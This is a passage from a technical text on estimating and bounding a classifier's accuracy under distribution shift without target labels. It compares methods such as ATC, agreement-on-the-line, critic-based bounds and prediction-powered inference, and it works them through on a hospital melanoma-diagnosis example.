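| Source prediction | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Target confidence | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The model is wrong on three of the ten source photographs, so we choose a threshold that three source confidences fall below, such as 0.78. Five of the ten target photographs have confidence below 0.78, which gives an estimated target accuracy of 50%. Using the average confidence on the target as the estimate gives 78% instead. That average is 6 points lower than on the source, so difference of confidences subtracts 6 points from the source accuracy and gives $70 - 6 = 64\%$.

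The photographs below the threshold don't have to be the ones that the model gets wrong. At the source, photograph 4 is a mistake above the threshold and photograph 9 is a right answer below it, and the two cancel out. In general,

$$\text{estimated error} - \text{true error} = P(\text{right, below } t) - P(\text{wrong, above } t).$$

The two terms are equal at the source by construction. ATC overstates accuracy whenever the target contains more confident mistakes than unconfident right answers.

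Garg and colleagues tested ATC on a wide range of shifts, mostly in images. Some target sets contained artificially corrupted images, and others contained new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. The BREEDS datasets, such as Living-17 and Nonliving-26, can add subtypes of a class that were absent from training. The table gives average errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The version of ATC in the table ranks predictions by negative entropy, $\sum_j f_j\log f_j$, which uses the probabilities of all classes instead of only the largest. The middle method trains two copies of a network from different random starting points and uses the rate at which they disagree as its estimate of the error rate.

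| Data and shift | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruption | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living-17, same subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
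| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best on every row, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most decisions, and a new hospital might encounter new subtypes. In the paper's summary, ATC's errors outside BREEDS range from 0.4 to 5.8 points, but the paper's results include an error of 7.1 points on a dataset of online comments.

### A distribution on which the threshold fails

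Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a simple setting with one reliable feature and one spurious feature. Suppose melanomas have irregularity scores spread evenly between 1 and 9, and benign lesions have scores spread evenly between −9 and −1. A colour cast, coded +1 or −1, matches the diagnosis for 80% of source patients. The classifier adds the irregularity score to three times the colour cast and diagnoses melanoma if the total is positive. Its confidence grows with the total's distance from zero.

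When the cast matches the diagnosis, the classifier is always right and the total is at least 4 away from zero. When the cast doesn't match, the total lies between −2 and 6 for a melanoma and between −6 and 2 for a benign lesion, so a quarter of these patients get the wrong diagnosis. The source error rate is therefore $0.2 \times 0.25 = 5\%$. ATC sets its threshold at a distance of 1 from zero, because a quarter of the mismatched totals, and so 5% of all source totals, lie between −1 and 1.

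If the cast matches for only 40% of the new hospital's patients, the true error rate rises to $0.6 \times 0.25 = 15\%$. ATC also estimates 15%, because the share of totals near zero triples with the error rate. The theorem covers any such change in the spurious feature.

Suppose instead that the cast is as reliable as before but the new hospital sees subtler lesions, with irregularity scores between 1 and 3 for melanomas and between −3 and −1 for benign lesions. The mismatched melanomas now have totals between −2 and 0. The classifier gets them all wrong, and the true error rate is 20%. Only half of these totals lie within 1 of zero, so ATC estimates 10%. Garg and colleagues warn that narrowing the range of the reliable feature makes ATC overstate accuracy, though in this example the estimate stays correct until the largest score falls below 4.

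### Agreement-on-the-line

Comparing many models provides information that one model's confidence doesn't. Miller and colleagues plotted the source accuracy of many models against their target accuracy and found that on many datasets the points lay almost on a straight line. This pattern, called *accuracy-on-the-line*, makes it possible to predict a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting the line requires target labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed that the line can be estimated without them. When the accuracies of neural networks lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree, which can be measured without labels, also lie on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept.

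The straight lines appear after a *probit* transformation $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The basic procedure is as follows:

1. Collect several networks trained for the same task, and measure the accuracy of each on held-out source data.
2. For every pair, measure how often the two networks agree on the source inputs and on the target inputs.
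3. Fit the line $\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{target}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{source}}) + b$ through the pairs.
4. Check that the points really lie close to a line. If they don't, stop.
5. Estimate each network's target accuracy as $\Phi\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{source}}) + b\right)$.

Baek and colleagues fitted such a line for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a newer test set, CIFAR-10.1, as the target. The slope was 0.857 and the intercept −0.205. For a network with 95% source accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645$, and the line gives $0.857 \times 1.645 - 0.205 = 1.205$. Since $\Phi(1.205) = 0.886$, the estimated target accuracy is 88.6%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%, so the estimate is off by less than a percentage point.

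A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often each particular network agrees with the others on the target. Write $z_s$ and $z_t$ for a network's transformed source and target accuracies. Every pair $h, h'$ then gives an equation,

$$\frac{z_t(h) + z_t(h')}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{target}}) + a\left(\frac{z_s(h) + z_s(h')}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{source}})\right),$$

and least squares finds the target accuracies that fit all the equations best. Like the earlier agreement formula, this method needs at least three networks.

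The next table lists the errors, in percentage points, and $R^2$, which is 1 when the agreement rates lie exactly on a line. Baek and colleagues used 50 networks for ImageNetV2 and at least 150 for each of the other shifts.

| Target | $R^2$ of the agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | Agreement rate used as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
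| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tumour tissue from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

The low $R^2$ values for Camelyon17 and iWildCam correctly indicate that accuracy isn't on a line there either. ATC has no comparable check, and its errors on those two datasets were about 12 points. ALine-D still did better than most alternatives on both, although average confidence beat it slightly on iWildCam (4.5 points). ATC was also weak for networks with low target accuracy, whereas ALine-D worked about equally well for good and bad networks.

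Passing the check doesn't guarantee a good estimate, because the agreement line can be straight and still differ from the accuracy line. CIFAR-10.2 has an $R^2$ of 0.996, but the agreement line has a slope of 0.839 and the accuracy line a slope of 0.768. For a network with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. The hospital would have no sign that its estimate was four points too high. The slopes can differ more for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests or nearest-neighbour classifiers, and Baek and colleagues found matching lines only for neural networks.

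Few hospitals have 150 networks, but Baek and colleagues showed that copies of one network saved at different stages of training can be enough. With these copies, the average estimation error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

Many classifiers are now made by taking a *foundation model*, a large network already trained on broad data, and training it a little further for a specific task (*fine-tuning*). Classifiers made from the same foundation model may make nearly the same predictions. Their agreement then falls less than their accuracy does, so the agreement line gives accuracy estimates that are too high.

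*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports which kinds of variation between fine-tuning runs prevent this. One set of runs started from different random values in the *head*, the final layer that turns the model's internal features into an answer. A second set used the same data in different orders, and a third used different random tenths of the data. The errors below are percentages of the true score, so an error of 10% on an accuracy of 50% is five percentage points.

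| What differed between runs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values of the head | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Choice of the data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Only random heads reliably made the two lines match. With the other kinds of variation, the classifiers agreed almost as often on the target as on the source, so the method predicted almost no loss of accuracy. For language tasks, the researchers could also combine classifiers built from different foundation models, in this case the older models GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. Image models can be harder to combine, because models pretrained differently may lie on different accuracy lines. The method was unreliable for models without fine-tuning.

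With both random heads and several base models, ALine-D had an error of 3.6% on the Amazon questions, compared with 24.4% for ATC. On ImageNetV2, though, ATC did better (3.0% against 8.4%). These comparisons include only shifts that passed the check, meaning that agreement had an $R^2$ above 0.95.

### Using a foundation model as a second opinion

A general-purpose model can also help to evaluate a specialised one. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP or SigLIP, which match images with text descriptions. Its method, FRAP, first rescales the general model's class scores so that its probabilities on the target data are as close as possible to the classifier's. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and treats the result as a stand-in for the true label. To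 score each image, FRAP multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by the stand-in's and adds up the products. It sets a threshold on this score using source labels, as ATC does.

Suppose the classifier gives melanoma a probability of 0.9 for each of two photographs. If CLIP gives it 0.7 for the first, the combined probability is 0.81 and the score is 0.75. If CLIP gives it 0.3 for the second, the combined probability is 0.64 and the score is 0.61. Using the classifier's confidence alone, both photographs would get the same score. Adding CLIP helps only if it can recognise melanoma, or at least doesn't share the classifier's mistakes.

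Across 18 combinations of image data and shift, FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for a thresholded optimal-transport method and about 8.5 for ATC. It was the best method on only six of the 18, and on handwritten digits its error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for average confidence. When Li and colleagues replaced the general model with random probabilities, the average error was 8.1, still lower than ATC's, so some of the improvement over ATC doesn't come from the general model's knowledge. The rescaling step doesn't always help either, since SigLIP had a lower error with its standard fixed scale (5.7) than with the fitted one (7.3).

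These results also show how much an estimator's measured error depends on the test. On naturally shifted CIFAR-10 images, ATC's error was about 3 points in Garg and colleagues' experiments and about 12 in Li and colleagues'. Li and colleagues included networks from several stages of training, and ATC's weakness on inaccurate networks might explain part of the difference. A published average error is therefore not a reliable margin of error for a hospital's own estimate.

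### Learning to predict accuracy from past evaluations

In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) train a small network, MetaEvaluator, to predict a model's accuracy from three measures of how far its internal outputs on a new dataset lie from those on its training data. The training examples come from a pool of reference models with known accuracies on many artificially shifted datasets. Each model has a short list of numbers, a *context vector*, so that MetaEvaluator can predict a large loss of accuracy for one model and a small loss for another at the same distance. To evaluate a new model on an unlabelled dataset, the analyst first runs it on labelled reference datasets and adjusts only its context vector.

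On image classification, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.8 points, compared with 17.5 for ATC and 9.7 for averaging the model's accuracy over the most similar labelled datasets. On translating questions into database queries, the error was 3.7 points, compared with 17.7 for ATC. Pham and colleagues used a separate text encoder to measure the distances for five language models that supplied only text, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the error was 4.7 points. ATC and difference of confidences systematically overestimated accuracy in these tests.

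MetaEvaluator relies on the new shift resembling those in its training data, and may be less accurate when it doesn't. In an earlier experiment on Living-17, Garg and colleagues used labelled shifts to fit a line from difference of confidences to true accuracy, then applied it to new subtypes. The line reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 without any fitting. Distance alone also can't show whether the new photographs are harder or easier than the old ones.

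### Agreement between language models

A model's agreement with itself is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) asked four commercial chat models which way each letter E pointed on an eye chart. On charts where all the letters pointed the same way, Gemini in its fast mode gave the same answer for every letter in 96% of trials. Its overall accuracy was 43%, because it often repeated one wrong direction for the whole chart.

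Agreement with the majority predicted accuracy much better, with a correlation of 0.998 across eight combinations of model and mode. Grok's fast mode agreed with the majority on 67.7% of letters and was right on 64.1%, while Gemini's fast mode agreed on 44.2% and was right on 43.0%. Agreement tracked accuracy because the majority was usually right. However, the majority included each model's own answers, and eight points from one task can't show that the relationship holds for other tasks. When language models share mistakes, as they did in Rozza and colleagues' tests, agreement can rank models well but still overstate their accuracy.

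Ranking methods by reliability is enough for some purposes. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) combines several scoring methods to link records that refer to the same person or organisation. It weights each method by the squared share of cases in which its first choice matches the consensus, so a method that matches 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.81 and one that matches half the time gets 0.25. These weights reduce the influence of an unreliable method without estimating its error rate.

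### Which estimator to use

| Method | Models needed | Labels needed | When it reports high accuracy wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | One | None, or source labels for temperature scaling | Mistakes increase but confidence stays high |
| ATC | One | Source | Confident mistakes outnumber unconfident right answers, as with subtler cases |
| Disagreement of two networks | Two | None | Both networks make the same mistakes |
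| Agreement-on-the-line | Three or more neural networks, preferably many | Source | Agreement falls less than accuracy, as with near-identical fine-tuned models |
| FRAP | One, plus a general model | Source | The general model shares the classifier's mistakes |
| MetaEvaluator | One, plus a pool of reference models | Many labelled reference datasets | The shift does more damage than reference shifts of the same size |

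ATC is a reasonable first choice when the hospital has one classifier and labelled source photographs. If it also has copies of the classifier saved during training, it can add agreement-on-the-line and check the $R^2$. If it has labelled photographs from several years or clinics, it should test the method by hiding one group's labels, estimating the accuracy on that group and comparing the estimate with the true accuracy. A good result is evidence only about similar shifts.

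Rehearsal doesn't help if the correct diagnoses for the same photographs change, and no estimator can detect such a change without target labels. Since these estimators often overestimate accuracy, a low estimate is a good reason to reject a classifier, but a high one isn't enough to approve it. Approval requires an upper bound on the error rate or some labels from the target.

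## Bounding error and adding a few target labels

A hospital that will only use a classifier with an error rate below 10% needs to know whether the true rate could be higher. An estimate that is right on average isn't enough, because it is too low about half the time. The confidence-based estimates do worse. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested them on shifts in 11 image datasets. For models trained in the ordinary way, ATC's estimated error was at least as high as the true error on only 30% of shifts. The estimates also fell further below the true error as it grew, so they were least reliable for the classifiers that a hospital most needs to reject.

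Without target labels, the hospital can instead look for an upper bound on the error rate, or test whether accuracy has fallen by more than it can accept. Both depend on assumptions that only target labels could confirm, but a few labels can replace those assumptions.

### An upper bound from a critic

Let $D_p(f, g)$ and $D_q(f, g)$ be the shares of source and target inputs on which two classifiers disagree. Rosenfeld and Garg define their *disagreement discrepancy* as

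$$\Delta(f, g) = D_q(f, g) - D_p(f, g).$$

A model's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the true labels $y^*$, so $R_q(f) = R_p(f) + \Delta(f, y^*)$, where the discrepancy $\Delta(f, y^*)$ is the increase in that disagreement from source to target. This discrepancy is unknown, so the method replaces it with the discrepancy of a *critic*, a second classifier trained to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it on the target. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true labels' discrepancy, the source error plus the critic's discrepancy is an upper bound on the target error.

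In the earlier lesion example, the model diagnoses melanoma whenever the border is irregular, which is the case for 27% of source lesions and 55% of target lesions. The best critic calls every lesion benign. It disagrees with the model only on the irregular lesions, so its discrepancy is $0.55 - 0.27 = 0.28$, and the bound is $0.19 + 0.28 = 0.47$. The true error rate was 0.15 under label shift and 0.37 under covariate shift, so the bound holds in both cases, and the hospital can use it without knowing which shift occurred.

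For a neural network, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the model, and give the critic either the network's internal features or its raw class scores as inputs. The critic is a linear classifier.
2. Train the critic to repeat the model's answers on source inputs and to give any other answer on target inputs. This needs no labels. Repeat from several starting points, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
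3. On held-out data, measure the model's source error and the critic's discrepancy.
4. Add the two, plus an allowance for sampling error.

With $n_s$ source and $n_t$ target inputs, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the condition on the critic is true:

$$R_q(f) \le \hat R_p(f) + \hat\Delta(f, g) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_s + 4n_t)\log(1/\delta)}{2n_sn_t}}.$$

For 5,000 inputs from each hospital and $\delta = 0.01$, the allowance is 4.8 percentage points. Some target sets in the experiments had as few as 68 images, and at that size the allowance is more than 18 points.

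The condition that the true labels have a smaller discrepancy than the critic can't be checked without labels because, apart from sampling error, it is equivalent to the target error being below the bound. The condition can also be false. If 40% of the regular lesions at the new hospital and a third of the irregular ones were melanomas, the error rate would be 0.55, but the photographs would be the same. If the inputs don't change at all, the critic's discrepancy is zero and the bound equals the source error, even if every label has been swapped.

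Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is unlikely in practice. Unlike the true labels, the critic is chosen to make the model look bad. Earlier research also suggests that some linear function of a network's features often predicts well even after a large shift, so the family of functions from which the critic is chosen probably includes one that closely matches the true labels. Older bounds of this type considered the worst pair of classifiers instead of the worst critic for one particular model, and were usually too large to be informative.

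The next table gives their results for $\delta = 0.01$. An estimate "covers" a shift if the true error is no higher than the estimate. *Domain-adversarial* training, in the last column, teaches a network to produce features that look the same for source and target inputs.

| Method | Average distance from the true error (points) | Shifts covered | Shifts covered, domain-adversarial models |
|---|---|---|---|
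| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 2% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17% | 2% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 18% |
| Critic on class scores, no allowance | 8.3 | 76% | 42% |
| Critic on class scores | 15.0 | 99% | 75% |
| Critic on all features | 28.1 | 100% | 100% |

The bound using all features was valid every time, but for classifiers trained the ordinary way it averaged 28 points above the true error, so a hospital that allows at most 10% error would reject nearly every classifier. The bound using only the class scores is tighter but fails much more often for domain-adversarial models. Rosenfeld and Garg expected this, because a critic can't treat source and target differently if the features hide the difference.

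A hospital might prefer to add a safety margin to ATC. Rosenfeld and Garg tested such margins by choosing them on all but one dataset and applying them to the remaining one. The resulting estimates fell somewhat short of the intended coverage, and their average error was larger than that of the critic's bound.

### Why the critic may not try hard enough

A critic that misses possible disagreements makes the bound too low. Disagreement is a yes-or-no quantity that gradient-based training can't maximise directly, so training minimises a smooth *surrogate loss* instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two classes, two common surrogates, including the one Rosenfeld and Garg introduced, can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of critics.

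Suppose there are ten possible diagnoses, and photographs of a certain kind make up 40% of the source and 60% of the target. The critic should disagree with the model on these photographs, because that would add $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ to the discrepancy. Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement loss compares the score of the model's class with the average score of the other nine. The critic that best balances this loss against the loss for agreement on the source still gives the model's class the highest score, so it agrees with the model and doesn't add the 0.2. With ten classes, this happens for any kind of photograph that is between 56% and 100% as common in the source as in the target.

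The proposed replacement is $-\log(1 - s_y)$, where $s_y$ is the probability that the critic gives to the model's class $y$. It penalises only that probability, so the critic can put the rest on one other class. Marchant and colleagues claim that this loss always leads to the right critic in the limit, but this does not always hold with more than two classes. In the same example, the loss is lowest when the model's class gets a probability of 0.4, however the critic divides the other 0.6. If the critic spreads the 0.6 evenly over nine classes, it still agrees with the model. The new loss therefore allows the right answer, which the old loss prevented, but does not guarantee it.

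In experiments, the new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. When Marchant and colleagues altered half of the target images to make the bound fail, the new loss found the largest discrepancy every time. However, for small $\delta$, the bounds from both losses failed more often than the formula permits. The domain-adversarial models among the 130 combinations might explain some of these failures.

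### Testing whether accuracy has dropped too far

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, turn the decision into a hypothesis test. The hospital chooses a margin $m$, the largest drop in accuracy that it would accept. The null hypothesis is that the drop is larger:

$$H_0: \mu_{\text{target}} < \mu_{\text{source}} - m,$$

where $\mu$ is the average estimated probability that the classifier is right. The filter returns "suitable" if the data reject this hypothesis and "inconclusive" otherwise. A hospital with too few photographs therefore gets no approval, whereas a test with "no change" as its null hypothesis would be more likely to pass a classifier when data are scarce.

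For each photograph, the filter computes 12 signals from the classifier's output, including the highest class probability, the entropy of the probabilities and the gap between the two highest raw scores. A logistic regression fitted on labelled source data combines these signals into an estimated probability that the classifier's answer is correct. A one-sided Welch's t-test then compares the average estimate on a separate source test set with the average on the target.

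Suppose the margin is 3 points and the average probability is 0.900 on 1,000 source photographs and 0.895 on 1,000 target photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both. The standard error of the difference is 0.0067, so the test statistic is $(0.895 - 0.900 + 0.03)/0.0067 = 3.7$, and the filter returns "suitable" at the 5% level. With only 50 target photographs the statistic would be 1.15, which is inconclusive.

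If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a false "suitable" is at most the chosen significance level, given independent and roughly normal data. This is a guarantee about estimated accuracy. It extends to true accuracy only if the estimated probabilities are calibrated on both distributions, or if the hospital knows how far off they are. Let $\delta_{\text{source}}$ and $\delta_{\text{target}}$ be the amounts by which the estimates exceed the true accuracies. The test must then use the margin

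$$m' = m + \delta_{\text{source}} - \delta_{\text{target}}.$$

If the estimate in the example is correct on the source but 5 points too high on the target, the corrected margin is −2 points. The estimated target accuracy must then be significantly above $0.900 + 0.02 = 0.92$ instead of $0.900 - 0.03 = 0.87$, so the filter returns "inconclusive". This is correct because the true accuracy has fallen by 5.5 points.

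Without target labels the hospital can't know $\delta_{\text{target}}$, and Pouget and colleagues state that this rules out any guarantee. They recommend labelling a small target sample from time to time to measure it, but their experiments did not correct for $\delta_{\text{target}}$. On satellite images, with a margin of zero, the filter never approved a model whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, though it approved a few with smaller drops. The nearly 29,000 tests behind these results reuse three trained models and 46 groups of target images, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would be. The filter covers only covariate shift.

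### What a few random labels buy

A hospital can bound a classifier's error rate on target photographs without any assumption about the shift by labeling a random sample of them. If the error rate is 10% or more, the chance that the classifier makes no mistakes on 29 random photographs is at most $0.9^{29} = 4.7\%$. A hospital that labels 29 photographs and finds no mistakes can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%. But a classifier with an error rate of 5% would pass this test only 23% of the time, so approving good classifiers reliably takes more labels.

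*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gets more out of each label by adding a model's predictions for the unlabelled data. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the classifier is right about photograph $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat c(x)$ be a prediction of $Y$ from a model that did not train on these labels. In the form that *PERRY* (2025), a paper on policy evaluation, gives for an average, the estimated accuracy from $N$ unlabelled and $n$ labelled photographs is

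$$\hat A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat c(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - \hat c(x_i)\right).$$

The first term is the model-based estimate, and the second uses the labels to correct its bias. Ulichney and Coston's estimator has the same structure, but it uses source labels for the correction, so it needs weights and an assumption about the shift.

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 unlabelled photographs, and the second model predicts that the classifier is right on 85% of them. Doctors label 200 more, chosen at random:

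| | Predicted right | Predicted wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 152 | 8 |
| Classifier wrong | 16 | 24 |

The classifier is right on 160 of the 200, but the second model predicts 168. The correction is $(160 - 168)/200 = -4$ points, so the estimated accuracy is $85 - 4 = 81\%$.

The labels alone give an estimate of 80%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/200} = 0.028$. Most of the uncertainty in the combined estimate comes from the differences $Y_i - \hat c(x_i)$. They are zero for 176 of the 200 photographs and have a variance of 0.118, so the combined estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.118/200 + 0.85 \times 0.15/10{,}000} = 0.025$.

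| Estimate | Accuracy | 95% interval | Labels needed for the same precision without predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 80.0% | 74.5% to 85.5% | 200 |
| Prediction-powered | 81.0% | 76.2% to 85.8% | 265 |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | 80.6% | 76.2% to 85.1% | 309 |

Bad predictions can make the original method worse than using the labels alone. If the second model's predictions were unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, the interval would extend 7.6 points to each side instead of 5.5. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adapting to the quality of the predictions. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, do so with a weight $w$:

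$$\hat A_w = \bar Y + w\left(\bar c_{\text{all}} - \bar c_{\text{labelled}}\right).$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the accuracy on the labelled photographs, and the other two averages are the mean predictions on all photographs and on the labelled ones. The best weight is the covariance of $Y$ and $\hat c$ divided by the variance of $\hat c$, which is 0.65 in this example. If the predictions are uncorrelated with $Y$, the weight is zero and the estimate is just $\bar Y$. In large samples, the estimate with the best weight is never less precise than $\bar Y$.

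How much it helps depends on the correlation $\rho$ between predictions and outcomes. If unlabelled photographs are plentiful, $n$ labels used with the predictions are about as informative as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels alone. The correlation in the example is 0.6. At 0.3, the 200 labels would be equivalent to about 220, and at 0.9 to about 1,050.

The predictions can come from any model. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) uses labels from an AI system and measures their bias with a small set of human labels. But the labelled photographs must be a random sample of the target. If doctors label only the lesions that worry them, the correction is wrong for the rest. Zou and colleagues extend the method to labelled and unlabelled inputs with different distributions, but this again requires the covariate shift assumption. The hospital can also use the labels from the same random sample to compare the classifier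 with one that uses only causal features.

### Evaluating several models with 20 labels

If the hospital has several classifiers, their scores also contain information about the missing labels. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines these scores in a method called SSME. Like Dawid and Skene's method, SSME uses EM, but it works with the classifiers' full probabilities. It fits their joint distribution within each class with a flexible smooth curve, so it doesn't assume independent errors. Where a true label is available, SSME keeps it fixed. It then draws labels for the other examples from the fitted probabilities, computes accuracy or any similar measure, and averages over many draws.

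With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSME estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average over five two-class tasks, while the next best method was off by 3.4. Compared with using labels alone, SSME reduced the error by a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels, but only 3.0 with 50 and 1.6 with 100.

SSME has no counterpart to the prediction-powered interval, since its proofs cover only a simplified version with normally distributed scores. It can also miss mistakes that all the classifiers share. If 5% of the lesions are melanomas without pigment, as in the earlier example, there is a 36% chance that the 20 labelled lesions include none of them. Shanmugam and colleagues also assume that labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, so the 20 labels must come from the new hospital.

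### Guarantees for every class

A classifier can have high average accuracy and still miss one disease nearly every time. One safeguard is a *prediction set*, a list of plausible diagnoses for each patient. The classifier scores how badly each diagnosis fits the photograph, and the list includes every diagnosis whose score is below a threshold. A class-wise guarantee requires the list to contain the true diagnosis for at least, say, 90% of patients with each disease.

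Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, report how far coverage in the worst class can fall below the average. On a 65-class shift from clip art to photographs, a single threshold chosen on source data covered 98.1% of examples overall but only 19.2% in the worst class. Using a separate source threshold for each class raised the worst class's coverage to 86.4% and doubled the average size of the prediction sets. On another shift, between two sets of recorded human movements, coverage in the worst class was about zero with both methods.

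If the shift is unrestricted, labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target data can't determine the right thresholds. The new hospital's melanomas might all be typical ones that the classifier scores well, or they might include unusual lesions that it scores badly. The photographs are the same in both cases, but the second requires a higher melanoma threshold. A rule that is safe in both cases must make some lists longer than the first case requires. Returning every diagnosis for every patient is always safe, but it gives no information about what any patient has.

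Target labels resolve this, at a cost that Han and colleagues calculate. If all $m$ labelled examples of a disease happen to fall among the 90% with the lowest scores, then even the highest score observed is too low to serve as the threshold. The chance of this is $0.9^m$. To be 95% confident about $K$ classes at once, their method requires

$$0.9^m \le \frac{0.05}{2K}.$$

With 60 classes, each class needs 74 labels, or 4,440 in total, before every class can have a threshold that excludes anything. Even with 79 labels per class, the lists were 4.4 times as long as those from ordinary target thresholds, which lack the 95% guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as long.

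Bringing every threshold within $\varepsilon$ of its ideal value requires a number of labels per class proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}\log K$, and $K$ times as many in total. Halving the permitted error therefore quadruples the number of labels needed. Han and colleagues prove that no method with fixed numbers of labels per class can improve on this rate in the worst case. If the type of shift is known, far fewer labels may be enough. Under label shift, for example, the source thresholds remain valid, so no target labels are needed.

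Random sampling requires many more labels when a disease is rare. With only two classes, melanoma and benign, the method needs at least 42 labels of each. If 10% of lesions are melanomas, doctors would have to label about 420 randomly chosen lesions to expect 42 melanomas.

A guarantee about the average patient needs far fewer labels. Standard *conformal prediction*, which sets one threshold from labelled target examples, can produce an informative 90% threshold from as few as nine labels, although its guarantee averages over possible labelled samples as well as patients. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the labelled target sample to train a second model that predicts where the classifier will fail, and the rest to set the threshold. The lists can then be longer for patients whose diagnoses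 are less reliable. The average guarantee holds for any shift, even if the second model is poor, but it doesn't ensure 90% coverage for each disease.

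## Reading stable predictors off a known causal graph

Labels from a new hospital can show how well a model does there, but someone has to collect them first. An analyst who knows the causal graph and which of its mechanisms may differ between hospitals can work out in advance which features will keep their relationship to the disease.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, record this knowledge in a *selection diagram*, which is the ordinary causal graph plus one or more extra nodes that stand for whatever differs between the two populations. An arrow runs from an extra node to each variable whose equation or noise might differ. The missing arrows matter most because each one is an assumption that a mechanism is the same in both populations.

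Take a single extra node $H$, for "hospital". If the label $Y$ is independent of $H$ given some features, then those features predict $Y$ in the same way at both hospitals, so they form an *invariant set*. *D-separation* is the rule for reading such independences off the graph. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and a *collider* is a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head, as in $H \to X \leftarrow Y$. A set of features blocks a path if either of these is true:

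- The set contains a variable on the path that is not a collider.
- The path has a collider, and the set contains neither the collider nor anything it affects, directly or indirectly.

If a set of variables blocks every path between $H$ and $Y$, it d-separates them, so $H$ and $Y$ are independent given that set in every distribution the graph allows.

Colliders work the opposite way from other variables because two unrelated causes become related once we know their common effect. Suppose we toss two coins and learn that at least one landed tails. If the first is heads, the second must be tails.

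### Eight feature sets for one disease

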